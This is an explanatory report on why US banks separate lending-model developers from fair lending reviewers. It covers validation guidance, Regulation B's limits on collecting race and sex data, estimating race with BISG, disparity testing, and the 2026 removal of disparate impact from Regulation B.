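# The separation between model developers and fairness reviewers in bank lending

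## How banks divide the work of building and checking lending models

US banks have used statistical models for decades to help decide who gets credit and on what terms. Federal law forbids them to discriminate in those decisions by race, sex and several other traits, so a bank that builds a lending model also needs to check it for discrimination. Many banks give the two jobs to different people. Often the people who build the model don't see the applicants' race or sex, or the results of the discrimination tests.

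*Black Loans Matter* (Weber, Botros and colleagues, 2020), written by two people at IBM and two at Wells Fargo, describes how banks keep internal walls between the people who develop models and the people who manage model risk. The walls shut developers out of the work of making a model fair. This is meant to stop them from gaming the system by making a model score well on a fairness test without making its lending correspondingly fairer. According to the paper, the drawbacks are that developers mostly can't evaluate or use state-of-the-art fairness algorithms and that the bank works inefficiently.

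This is practitioners' testimony. Weber and colleagues don't count the banks with such walls or compare models built with and without them. They also recommend a fairness algorithm, so they had some stake in the complaint. The best support came six years later in *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Several described the same wall, and one engineer had left a job partly because of it. This is also testimony, and the sample doesn't represent the industry or include anyone from a smaller institution. But it is good evidence that the wall exists at a number of lenders and that people who work behind it find that it slows their work. Neither paper measured how much slower the work gets or how much less fair the models are.

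### One credit card model, from design to launch

Banks commonly sort their staff into three "lines of defense" against risk. The first line is the business units that take risks, including the people who build models. The second is the risk and compliance units that check the first, and the third is internal audit, which checks whether the whole system works. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit drew up from discussions with Citibank, Fifth Third, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony, describes the technical part of a new model's path through a bank. It leaves out fair lending compliance because federal regulators were rewriting those rules at the time, so the interviews are the better guide to that part.

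A model developer in the first line assembles records of past borrowers and chooses the inputs, such as payment history, how much of their available credit people use, and how long they have had credit. The developer then trains versions of a model to predict who will default and compares them, often by AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen past borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the model rates every defaulter as riskier than every non-defaulter. The developer documents the choices made and proposes one version, called the "champion".

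The model risk team, in the second line, validates the champion. Validators who had no part in building it check that it is sound and performs as expected. They rebuild the model from its data, question the choice of data and inputs, and test it on data from later borrowers that was not used to build it. If they object to something basic, such as the data the developer used, the developer may have to redo much of the work. Many banks therefore let validators comment on the main design choices while the developer is still building, and keep only the formal verdict separate.

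The fair lending team is a compliance unit, usually also in the second line, and its job is to find out whether the model discriminates. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 lists the protected characteristics, the traits on which a lender may not discriminate: race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and having exercised one's rights under consumer credit law. A lender can go wrong in two ways:

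- **Disparate treatment** means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, with or without hostility. A model that took race as an input would be a plain case.
- **Disparate impact** means a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without enough business justification, or when a less harmful practice would serve.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the Act, has removed disparate impact from those rules, though Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found it in the Act itself. Disparate impact has been the main concern with models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who worked in Wells Fargo's model risk unit, wrote in *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms* that disparate treatment usually arises where people exercise judgment. A model that never sees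 race can still rely on other variables that stand in for race.

The fair lending team typically starts by rating a model's risk. A model that approves or rejects credit card applicants directly affects consumers, so it gets the fullest review. The team checks the inputs for protected traits and obvious proxies for them, then measures how the model would treat each group.

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a model would approve 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, its AIR is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Equal rates would give 1. In employment cases, people often cite an "80% rule" based on this kind of ratio (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, 2022), and 0.75 would fall short of it. A lawyer and an engineer told Black and colleagues that regulators have given no concrete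 guidance on exactly how to test for disparities in lending. The ratio also doesn't show why the rates differ, and higher courts generally expect a comparison of *qualified* applicants, so 0.75 is a reason to look further but doesn't prove discrimination.

Looking further usually includes a search for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), a model that meets the lender's business need about as well but with smaller disparities between groups. If the champion has an AUC of 0.800 and an AIR of 0.75, a version with an AUC of 0.798 and an AIR of 0.85 would be a candidate. Whether it qualifies depends on how much accuracy the bank will give up. Black and colleagues found that banks nearly always made this decision ad hoc, and one engineer said the model risk and fair lending staff had to "hash it out".

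A business executive makes the final decision. The executive may ignore the fair lending team's advice and launch the original model, taking on the legal risk. Technical staff then move the model into the bank's live systems, and the bank monitors it for signs that applicants or the economy have changed.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

The fair lending team has to know which applicants are Black to compute that 0.75, but for a credit card it usually doesn't. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from asking applicants about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because another law requires many mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race and sex. Lenders may also ask to test themselves for discrimination, provided applicants are free not to answer. Kumar and colleagues say such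 self-testing is very uncommon, and cite the suggestion that lenders fear the data would support claims against them.

The usual workaround is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability of a person's race or ethnicity from surname and address. The CFPB published the version it used in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). The analyst first looks up the surname in a census list of 151,671 names, which gives the breakdown of each name's bearers among six racial and ethnic groups. Of people called Smith, 73% report being non-Hispanic white, so every applicant called Smith starts at 73%. Next, software places the address in a small census area, and the analyst finds, for each group, what share of the country's adults in that group live there. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

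P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means that the analyst rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For a Smith in an invented area that is home to 2 in every million of the country's white adults and 12 in every million of all other adults, the products are 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 for white and 0.27 × 12 = 3.24 for everyone else. The probability of being white drops from 73% to 1.46 / (1.46 + 3.24), or 31%.

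The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. It also doesn't cover the roughly 10% of the population whose surnames aren't on the list, and the CFPB left such applicants out of its analysis. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minority groups, and its surname files omit many minority surnames because too few people have them.

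The main weakness arises later, when an analyst turns the probabilities into approval rates. One common method sets a cutoff, say 50%, and counts everyone above it as a member of the group. The choice of cutoff can raise or lower the measured disparity. Another method, weighting, counts people in fractions. An applicant with an 80% probability of being Black adds 0.8 to the Black total and 0.2 to the white total. Even when every probability is correct, weighting gives the wrong answer if approval is related to race in ways that name and address don't capture.

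The card model can show why the weighting method understates the disparity. In this example, 1,000 applicants each have an 80% probability of being Black, and another 1,000 each have a 20% probability. All the others in both groups are white. The true approval rates are 30% for Black applicants and 40% for white applicants. The first group has 800 Black and 200 white applicants, so the bank approves 240 + 80 = 320 of them. In the second group, it approves 60 + 320 = 380. The weighting method assigns Black applicants 0.8 × 320 + 0.2 × 380 = 332 approvals out of 1,000, and white applicants 368 out of 1,000. The estimated AIR is therefore 332 / 368 = 0.90, while the true AIR is 0.75. The estimate is too high because each racial group's total includes some of the other's approvals, which brings the two rates closer together.

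In this example, we can recover the two true approval rates, b and w. The first thousand gives 0.8b + 0.2w = 0.32, the second gives 0.2b + 0.8w = 0.38, and the only solution is b = 0.30 and w = 0.40. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, propose essentially the same calculation on a large scale, using ordinary regression. Their method requires that, once race is known, name and address provide no further information about approval. A lender whose decisions track neighborhood income would violate this condition. For such cases, Fisher and colleagues suggest estimating race from the surname alone, which gives noisier results.

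They tested the idea on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, in a partly simulated exercise where they knew the true values. With weighting and the standard race probabilities, the typical error in the Black/white AIR was 10.6 percentage points. Their method reduced it to 2.2, partly because it used race probabilities that better matched mortgage applicants. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) also found that BISG's errors are often correlated with the outcome under study, which generally makes disparities look smaller than they are. In small-business loan data that Fisher and colleagues cite, BISG with weighting put the approval gap at 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when the researchers estimated race from images.

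A fair lending team could pass a model at 0.90 that it would have flagged at 0.75, and a developer who never sees the calculation cannot notice.

### Two separations that people speak of as one

The word "wall" is often used for two arrangements with different purposes, without distinguishing them. Under validation independence, the people who pass or fail a model should be objective enough to challenge those who built it. The demographic-data restriction limits who may see applicants' actual or estimated race, ethnicity or sex. At some of the institutions that Black and colleagues heard about, it also limits who may see the results computed from that data. One engineer said that developers whose model fails are told they must change it but don't know how, because they may not see the analysis.

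The data restriction probably accounts for most of the loss of modern fairness algorithms, which Weber and colleagues blamed on the separation between development and model risk. Debiasing methods use demographic information to reduce group disparities, either while training a model or while choosing among finished ones, so developers without that information can't run them. Independent validation doesn't prevent developers from using these methods. Validators already give early comments on technical questions, which suggests that they can discuss a fair amount with developers and remain independent.

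A bank can have either separation without the other:

| | Developers may not see demographic data or results | Developers may see at least the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People outside the development team judge the model** | The full wall, as several interviewees described it | Developers get disparity figures while they build; outsiders still give the verdict |
| **The development team judges its own model** | Some team members build, and designated colleagues run the disparity tests | The same people build, test and adjust |

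Some institutions do not fully separate model development from disparity testing. A lawyer told Black and colleagues about one where developers use an automatic tool that estimates disparities during development without showing them anyone's race. Others reported that some firms are moving disparity tests into the first line. There, the team builds the best-performing model it can, "draws a line", and only then begins the disparate impact analysis, which is clearly assigned to specific people. This can keep demographic data away from the people fitting the model, but the testers belong to the business whose model they are testing.

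### The reasons for keeping people apart

People in the industry usually start by defending the separation as a way to avoid disparate treatment. They say developers who never have race data can't put race into a model. An engineer told Black and colleagues that modelers didn't get the data because nobody wanted "race or ethnicity, or anything like that in a model". A bank lawyer said that people in the industry don't think they may factor demographics directly into building a model, even to lessen discrimination. This argument for restricting data applies most directly to information about individual applicants, and less to a single ratio such as 0.75, which doesn't reveal anyone's race.

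Weber and colleagues say the reason for the separation is to prevent gaming, which has more to do with the results. A developer who can see the fairness score, or run the test at will, can keep adjusting the model until it passes. Withholding the score leaves developers without a target to adjust toward, and having someone else run the test keeps them from choosing a version that flatters the model.

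Banks keep model validation independent so that it is objective. FinRegLab argues that the risks a bank takes with a model are often large relative to its appetite for risk, and that complex systems tend to fail in ways their builders didn't expect. It compares independent review to red teaming, where a company has people attack its own software to find the weak points. The same argument would apply to bank models that have nothing to do with race or sex.

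## Finding out what the law and supervisors require

The separation is based partly on rules and partly on what banks have inferred from them. The rules come from bank supervisors' guidance, which covers who should check a model, and Regulation B, which covers what a lender may ask applicants about themselves and what it may do with the answers.

### What supervisors expect of validators

For fifteen years the main text on validating bank models was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. The guidance attached to it was joint work with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. On April 17, 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model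 Risk Management* (2011) and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compare like this on independence:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **How independent validators should be** | "a degree of independence" from development and use | "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| **Who they should be** | Generally people with no responsibility for the model and no stake in the verdict | Experts with enough standing to get changes made |
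| **Whether the organization chart matters** | Separate reporting lines can help, but actions and outcomes decide | The rigor of the review matters, rather than the structure |

Even the older wording was fairly relaxed about separation. The agencies wanted "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them addressed. They thought people would challenge a model more willingly if they were more separate from its development, but they also wrote that independence "is not an end in itself". Developers could do some of the validation work themselves, provided an independent party reviewed it critically and ran further checks. In describing validation, the agencies did not tell banks to keep test results from a model's developers. Such a requirement would be odd, since developers usually have to fix the problems validators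 find.

Under SR 26-2, effective challenge begins during development and continues for as long as the bank uses the model. Validators who comment on a half-built model are doing what the agencies describe, and the guidance doesn't support holding all criticism until the end. The agencies still want separation, with clear roles and attention to conflicts of interest, such as mismatched incentives between development and validation groups. A bank that let developers approve their own card model would have trouble showing that anyone objective had challenged it.

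A bank can also depart from SR 26-2 without much risk. The agencies wrote that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticize a bank for non-compliance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) limits this to non-compliance "alone". According to a footnote in SR 26-2, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. The agencies also expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so a small lender that copies a large bank's three lines of defense mostly does so by choice.

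### Whether fairness testing is still part of model risk

SR 11-7 gave model risk teams a reason to think that asking about discrimination was part of their job. The agencies defined model risk broadly, as the harm that could follow when a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a sound one, and their examples included damage to a bank's reputation. A credit card model that turned away qualified Black applicants could cause such damage.

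In SR 26-2, model risk means the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. The Federal Reserve had already dropped reputational risk from its bank examinations in June 2025, according to a note at the top of its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to the old guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on "Safety and Soundness and Compliance Issues".

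One can still argue that validators should review fairness, because discrimination can have financial consequences for a bank through lawsuits and settlements. A fairness test is also a model by the agencies' definition, which covers complex methods that use statistical theory to turn data into estimates. BISG fits that definition well, and the agencies generally treat models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others. In the card example, the weighting method gave an AIR of 0.90 when the true figure was 0.75. Validators are supposed to find errors like that. They could check whether the fair lending team's measurements are sound without taking a view on how much disparity the bank should accept.

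These arguments give the model risk team grounds to look at fairness if it wants to, but they don't clearly require it to test lending models for discrimination. A bank that wanted to keep fairness out of model risk could use the new definition to defend that choice.

The 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, such as one that scores card applicants from their payment histories. The agencies also expect banks to choose suitable controls for excluded tools, such as a language model that summarizes applicants' bank statements for an underwriter. According to the OCC, the agencies planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

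### What a lender may ask, and who may see the answers

Any binding duty has to come from discrimination law. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, the part of Regulation B that limits what lenders can ask, bans questions about race and sex but not age. A card issuer can therefore test for age discrimination with applicants' real ages, but it has to estimate their race. The ban covers only asking, so a lender doesn't break it by using BISG to estimate race from names and addresses it already has.

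The exceptions determine where real data on race and sex exists:

- For a loan to buy or refinance the applicant's main home, the lender must ask for ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, applicants may decline to answer. The lender then notes their ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from their surname or appearance.
- Many small business lenders must ask about the ethnicity, race and sex of a business's principal owners.
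- A lender that asks in order to test itself for discrimination has to tell applicants so, and to add that it may not hold their answer or their silence against them.
- A lender may ask when it needs the information to decide who is eligible for a special purpose credit program, which offers credit to people who would otherwise struggle to get it. Since July 2026 for-profit lenders may no longer limit these programs by race, color, national origin or sex, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary.
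- A court order, or an agreement with an enforcement agency, can require a lender to collect the data.

The small business exception is unusual in restricting which employees may see the owners' answers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires these lenders to keep the answers, where feasible, from underwriters and anyone else who helps decide an application. This is the closest the federal rules come to requiring a wall between model developers and fairness reviewers. But the restriction concerns people who decide particular applications, and it would have to be read broadly to cover a developer who builds a scoring model for all of them.

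### What a lender may do with the answers

The CFPB regulates the use of this information separately. *Comment for 1002.6*, its official commentary on evaluating applications, generally allows a lender to consider anything it has learned about an applicant. But the lender may not judge creditworthiness by information it had no right to ask for or could use only for a self-test. A bank that asks applicants their race to test itself can't use the answers to calculate their credit scores.

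Banks have inferred a much broader rule from this, that the people who build models shouldn't see the data at all. This precaution is sensible in one respect, because a bank whose developers never had race data can easily show that they didn't use it. But a bank could also comply by checking the finished model's inputs, or by giving developers only aggregate figures such as the AIR, which can't enter anyone's credit score. It is harder to say whether a bank may use individual race data to *train* a model that doesn't take race as an input, and the answer depends on the method.

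The 2026 amendments to Regulation B give cautious lawyers a new concern. Under a comment the CFPB added, neutral criteria that act as proxies for race or another protected characteristic are still unlawful if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of that characteristic. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the amendments, reproduces the comment.

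The word "advantaging" could matter a great deal to developers. Suppose a developer sees the AIR of 0.75, replaces one input with another, and brings the ratio up to 0.85. A white applicant rejected by the new model might argue that the developer picked the new input as a stand-in for race, to help Black applicants. The bank's records of what the developer knew would be evidence. If the developer had never seen the ratio, this argument would be much harder to make.

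The bank would reply that an input predicting default doesn't become a proxy for race just because somebody noticed its effect on approval rates. That seems the better reading, since the comment covers only criteria that actually function as proxies. But the wording has been in force only since July 2026, and a bank's lawyers may not want its model to be the test case.

### Whether hiding results keeps them privileged

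Lawyers may also want to keep test results out of court. If a bank measures an AIR of 0.75 and launches the model anyway, the measurement could help someone who sues the bank. If the measurement is privileged, the bank can refuse to hand it over.

Regulation B gives lenders a limited privilege for voluntary self-tests. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, government agencies and applicants may not obtain the results of such a test for use against the lender under the Act, as long as the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. They may still obtain the results to set a penalty once a court has found a violation. A test qualifies only if it creates information that isn't in the lender's loan and application files and can't be derived from them. The usual example is sending people to pose as applicants to see how staff treat them. The CFPB's commentary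 excludes the ordinary fairness test: "a statistical analysis of data derived from existing loan files is not privileged."

An AIR calculated from past card applications is that kind of analysis. The regulation excludes information derived from application files, even if the lender has aggregated or reorganized it, and BISG uses the names and addresses in those files. A bank might argue that BISG creates new information by adding census figures, but the privilege probably doesn't protect this usual way of testing. If the bank had instead asked applicants for their race under the self-test exception, their answers would be new information and the privilege could apply, but Kumar and colleagues described that practice as very uncommon.

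The privilege has also become less useful in 2026. It doesn't apply to suits brought only under a state's fair lending law, and plaintiffs may now bring more disparate impact cases under state law. It also covers only tests of compliance with the Act or Regulation B. If the Act doesn't prohibit disparate impact, as the CFPB now maintains, a bank that tests for disparate impact is arguably testing compliance with some other law, and the privilege wouldn't cover the results.

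Even a bank that has the privilege gains little by hiding results from its own developers, because sharing results with colleagues isn't among the ways to lose it. The bank can lose the privilege by disclosing the results to an applicant, a government agency or the public, by using them in its defense, or by failing to produce certain records. However, the bank must have designed and used the test specifically to check compliance, so a bank that routinely used the test to tune models might weaken its claim.

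The attorney-client privilege is a more plausible reason for secrecy, and the CFPB's commentary confirms that a lender may claim it too. It protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, so a bank that wants this protection typically has its lawyers commission the analysis. The lawyers then have a reason to limit who reads the report, because wide circulation makes it look more like ordinary business information. This probably keeps some results from some developers, but there is little public evidence about how often. Lawyers can still share advice with employees who need it to do their jobs, which would likely include a developer who has to repair a model.

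### The removal of disparate impact from Regulation B

From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The CFPB proposed removing that statement in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, and published the final rule as proposed on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21, and Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for an effects test.

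The dispute is over whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims, a question the Supreme Court has never ruled on. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB points out that the Court decides this statute by statute and looks in particular for wording about the *effects* of a practice. The Court has accepted such claims under laws on employment, age discrimination at work, and housing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes it unlawful "to discriminate against any applicant" on the listed grounds, and the CFPB finds no wording about effects there. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied entirely on congressional committee reports for the effects test.

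NCLC replies that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other traits, and that the Supreme Court read similar words to cover disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established the doctrine in employment law. The Senate report on the 1976 version of the Act cites *Griggs* as a guide and states that courts may consider the effects of a creditor's practices. Congress has amended the Act several times since then without changing the effects test.

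The committee reports are good evidence of what Congress intended in 1976, but they will carry less weight with judges who rely only on the text. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. So the CFPB can remove the effects test from its regulation, but its interpretation of the Act doesn't bind the courts.

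Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington, together with the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that sell fair lending analysis and software. Besides their argument about the Act, the plaintiffs argue that the CFPB gave the public only 32 days to comment, that it didn't properly count the rule's costs, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, had no lawful authority to issue the rule. Mayer Brown's *CFPB Sued Over Fair Lending Rule Under Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026), another law firm's analysis, predicts a hard fight over whether the nonprofits have suffered an injury that lets them sue. The firm thinks the companies have a stronger case on that point because they claim to have lost business.

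The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders are subject to it now. The two sides agreed to let Judge Beryl Howell decide the case without a trial, based on written arguments and the CFPB's own record. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the plaintiffs' next brief is due on December 22, 2026, and the CFPB's last one on January 12, 2027. The blog predicts an appeal whoever wins and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

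The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the other suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. NCLC, whose lawyers represent both groups, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The two courts could reach different answers, so a bank designing a review process in December 2026 shouldn't count on either outcome.

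### Where disparate impact still applies

Mortgage lenders have the least reason to change anything. The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, build or improve a home and loans that use a home as security, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Act allows disparate impact claims. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but that wouldn't undo the Court's decision.

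The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover ordinary credit cards, car loans or student loans. State law is the main remaining source of disparate impact rules for these products. NCLC counts credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, although not all of them clearly cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, National Fair Housing Alliance).

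In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its lending model. One of the model's inputs was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to start testing. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case doesn't settle what Massachusetts law requires, but it did concern a neutral input of the kind a developer chooses.

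Applicants can also still sue lenders for disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but their claims are weaker because they must persuade the court that the CFPB has misread the Act. The older civil rights statutes that people sometimes use against lenders require proof of intentional discrimination, so they don't cover disparate impact.

### A weaker reason to test and the same reason to restrict data

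A card issuer that considered only federal enforcement would now test its models less and keep its model developers separate from its fairness reviewers. The CFPB holds that a model with neutral inputs and an AIR of 0.75 doesn't violate the Act unless someone intended the result, even if the bank could easily have found a fairer model. The OCC has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations, according to Cooley. Using an applicant's race in a credit decision is still disparate treatment, and the 2026 rule didn't change the limits on collecting and using demographic data.

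There is already some sign of this. SolasAI alleges in the lawsuit that clients have cut their spending on its services. The company needs to show a loss to sue, so the allegation isn't neutral evidence, and it doesn't show what those clients do in-house.

State law works against the trend, at least for a lender that uses one model across the country and has to satisfy the strictest state where it operates. The lender's test results probably have no self-test privilege, so a state attorney general could obtain them unless another privilege applies. But if the lender doesn't test, it may face the same complaint that Massachusetts made against Earnest. Testing and acting on the results looks safer than ignoring a bad result or not testing at all. However, acting on the results usually means getting a developer to change the model, which is difficult when the developer can't find out what was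 wrong with it.

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit also argue that lenders with several kinds of loan will now need one set of compliance rules for mortgages, where disparate impact clearly applies, and another for everything else. A bank could avoid this by testing all its models to the mortgage standard. That would cost more than doing only what the CFPB's rule requires, but it would protect the bank if a court restored the effects test.

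### Whether any rule requires the wall

European law also restricts access to sensitive data to prevent misuse, but it allows a model's developer to be one of the authorized people. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10(5) allows the companies that develop high-risk systems to process sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't work. They must limit access to authorized people and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the companies that use them, as part of a package that led to an amendment of the Act in 2026.

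US lenders have no such explicit permission, which helps to explain why their lawyers are cautious. But neither the old nor the new model risk guidance requires a bank to hide fairness results from developers, and neither do Regulation B's rules on collecting and using demographic data. Supervisors want somebody objective to challenge the model, and the law forbids banks from judging applicants by race. Banks themselves went further and chose to keep figures such as the AIR from the people who build the model.

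They may have had good reasons, such as the new comment on intentional proxies, attorney-client privilege, or a worry that developers will game the test. But these reasons call for different restrictions. A bank can keep individual race data from developers and still show them a ratio. If it hides the ratio to prevent gaming, that is a choice about how to run its tests, and the bank can change it without asking a regulator.

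## Sending a model through separate fair lending review

A bank that keeps fairness results from its developers still has to get their models through fair lending review. The review usually starts with a risk rating and a check of the inputs, followed by a hand-over, a disparity test and a decision. A model that fails goes back to the developer for rework and then to the model risk team for another validation. The credit card model is again the example, here at a bank with the full wall, where developers see neither demographic data nor fairness results.

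### From risk rating to re-validation

Fair lending staff first give the card model a high risk rating. The rating depends on the model's purpose and not on anyone's race, so the bank has no obvious reason to hide it from the developer. *Lessons Learned*, a set of slides by Charles River Associates consultants Courchane and Gailey, recommends an earlier step, in which the lender lists every model it uses, including those it bought, and picks out the ones that could produce different outcomes for different customers. Courchane and Gailey also warn lenders not to hide a credit model inside a fraud model. If a "fraud" score mostly rejects people who look unlikely to repay, it works as a credit model and needs the same review as the card model.

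A model subject to fair lending law may still go untested for disparities. A lawyer at one bank told Black and colleagues that the bank often saw no value in statistical testing when the inputs were ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change after seeing the results.

Next, reviewers go through the inputs. A former regulator described lists of "green", "yellow" and "red" variables. Green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and developers can't use red ones. Developers generally know roughly what is on such lists, because they remember which inputs caused trouble in earlier models. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) notes that leaving those inputs out from the start saves rounds of review later. However, Courchane and Gailey point out that a modeler with no fair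 lending experience probably wouldn't worry about neighborhood characteristics.

Reviewers with access to race estimates can also measure how closely each input tracks race and compare that with how closely it tracks the model's performance. Some people in the industry told FinRegLab that this comparison is too simple, since an input isn't a proxy for race just because its correlation with race is slightly higher. A better test is to examine one group at a time. If an input correlates strongly with being Black but doesn't help predict default *among* Black applicants, it may be a proxy for race. Behind the full wall, the developer would learn that the reviewers had rejected an input but wouldn't see these calculations.

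At the hand-over, the developer submits the champion model with its documentation and stays available for questions. The developer has not yet seen how the model affects different groups. Fair lending testing often begins only at this point, and some lenders finish validation first. The fair lending team must understand the model before testing it, and a lawyer told Black and colleagues that explaining a model well enough to another team takes "a lot of time".

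For the disparity test, the fair lending team runs a set of applicants through the model, works out whom it would approve at a given score cut-off, and uses their estimated race to calculate the AIR. The developer sees none of this. The team may not know the final cut-off yet, and the score may be only one part of the lending decision. Suppose the card model's AIR of 0.75 came from a strict cut-off, and the business later loosens it so that the model approves 45% of Black applicants and 55% of white applicants. The AIR rises to 0.82 without any change to the model.

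Lenders also use different tests. For interest rates, many use the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the overall spread. One lawyer's institution compares the model's predictions for each group with that group's past default rates. If the model doesn't widen the historical gap, the institution considers the model's fair lending risk low. The card model could pass that test and still have an AIR of 0.75. An engineer said firms mostly test credit models only for race and sex, although the law covers several other traits.

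The team asks whether the disparity is too large to be due to chance and whether it is large enough to matter. Courts and regulators have not set a threshold for the second question, so lenders choose their own. FinRegLab cites a report in which a lender's outside monitor used an AIR below 0.90 as the threshold. Both the card model, at 0.75, and the alternative, at 0.85, fall below it. The team would therefore need to search further even if it adopted the alternative, which would pass the 80% rule from employment law.

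The developer may hear only that the model failed. If the business wants to launch it anyway, staff typically write a memo justifying the decision to regulators. According to one participant, the memo describes the model, its variables, and its performance, then gives the test results and any less discriminatory alternatives the bank found, with the reasons it did or didn't adopt them. A developer fully separated from fairness review could supply the first three items but couldn't read the rest.

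The separation causes the most trouble when developers have to rework a model. An engineer described a "back and forth" in which developers tried to fix a model without seeing the analysis. They may not know which group the model disadvantages or how far it fell short. A developer might guess that length of credit history is the problem and remove it, and then find that the AUC has dropped and the model has failed again. A change that helps Black applicants can also hurt Asian applicants, and people in the industry told FinRegLab that this happens fairly regularly.

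The fair lending team can reduce developers' guesswork without showing them any applicant's race. At some firms, compliance staff use demographic data to remove model inputs or identify the ones that deserve attention. Developers generally don't need demographic data to propose a change to a model, but testing whether the change worked always requires it, so they have to wait for the fair lending team's results.

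A changed model may also need a new validation. In its 2026 framework, FinRegLab writes that changes made to a champion during other compliance work will "reset or trigger supplemental" review by the model risk team. Its example is work on adverse action notices, the letters that give rejected applicants the reasons for the decision, but a change made for fairness raises the same questions about whether the model is sound. Banks usually work on those notices after approving a champion, so a late fairness failure could mean redoing that work as well.

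Developers can normally see the validators' objections, so they may get detailed criticism of a model's data and design but only one word about its fairness.

### What the interviews show about the wall

Much of this detail comes from interviews by Black and colleagues, who approached more than 100 people, some directly and others through professional contacts and referrals. The 35 who agreed came from dozens of organizations. By main role, they were 11 engineers, 10 people from third parties such as vendors, 7 lawyers and 7 regulators, although a few had held more than one of these jobs. After a pilot with six people, the researchers interviewed each participant for up to an hour about how their organization tests models, who makes the decisions, and what happens when a test finds a disparity. One researcher coded each transcript and another checked the interpretation.

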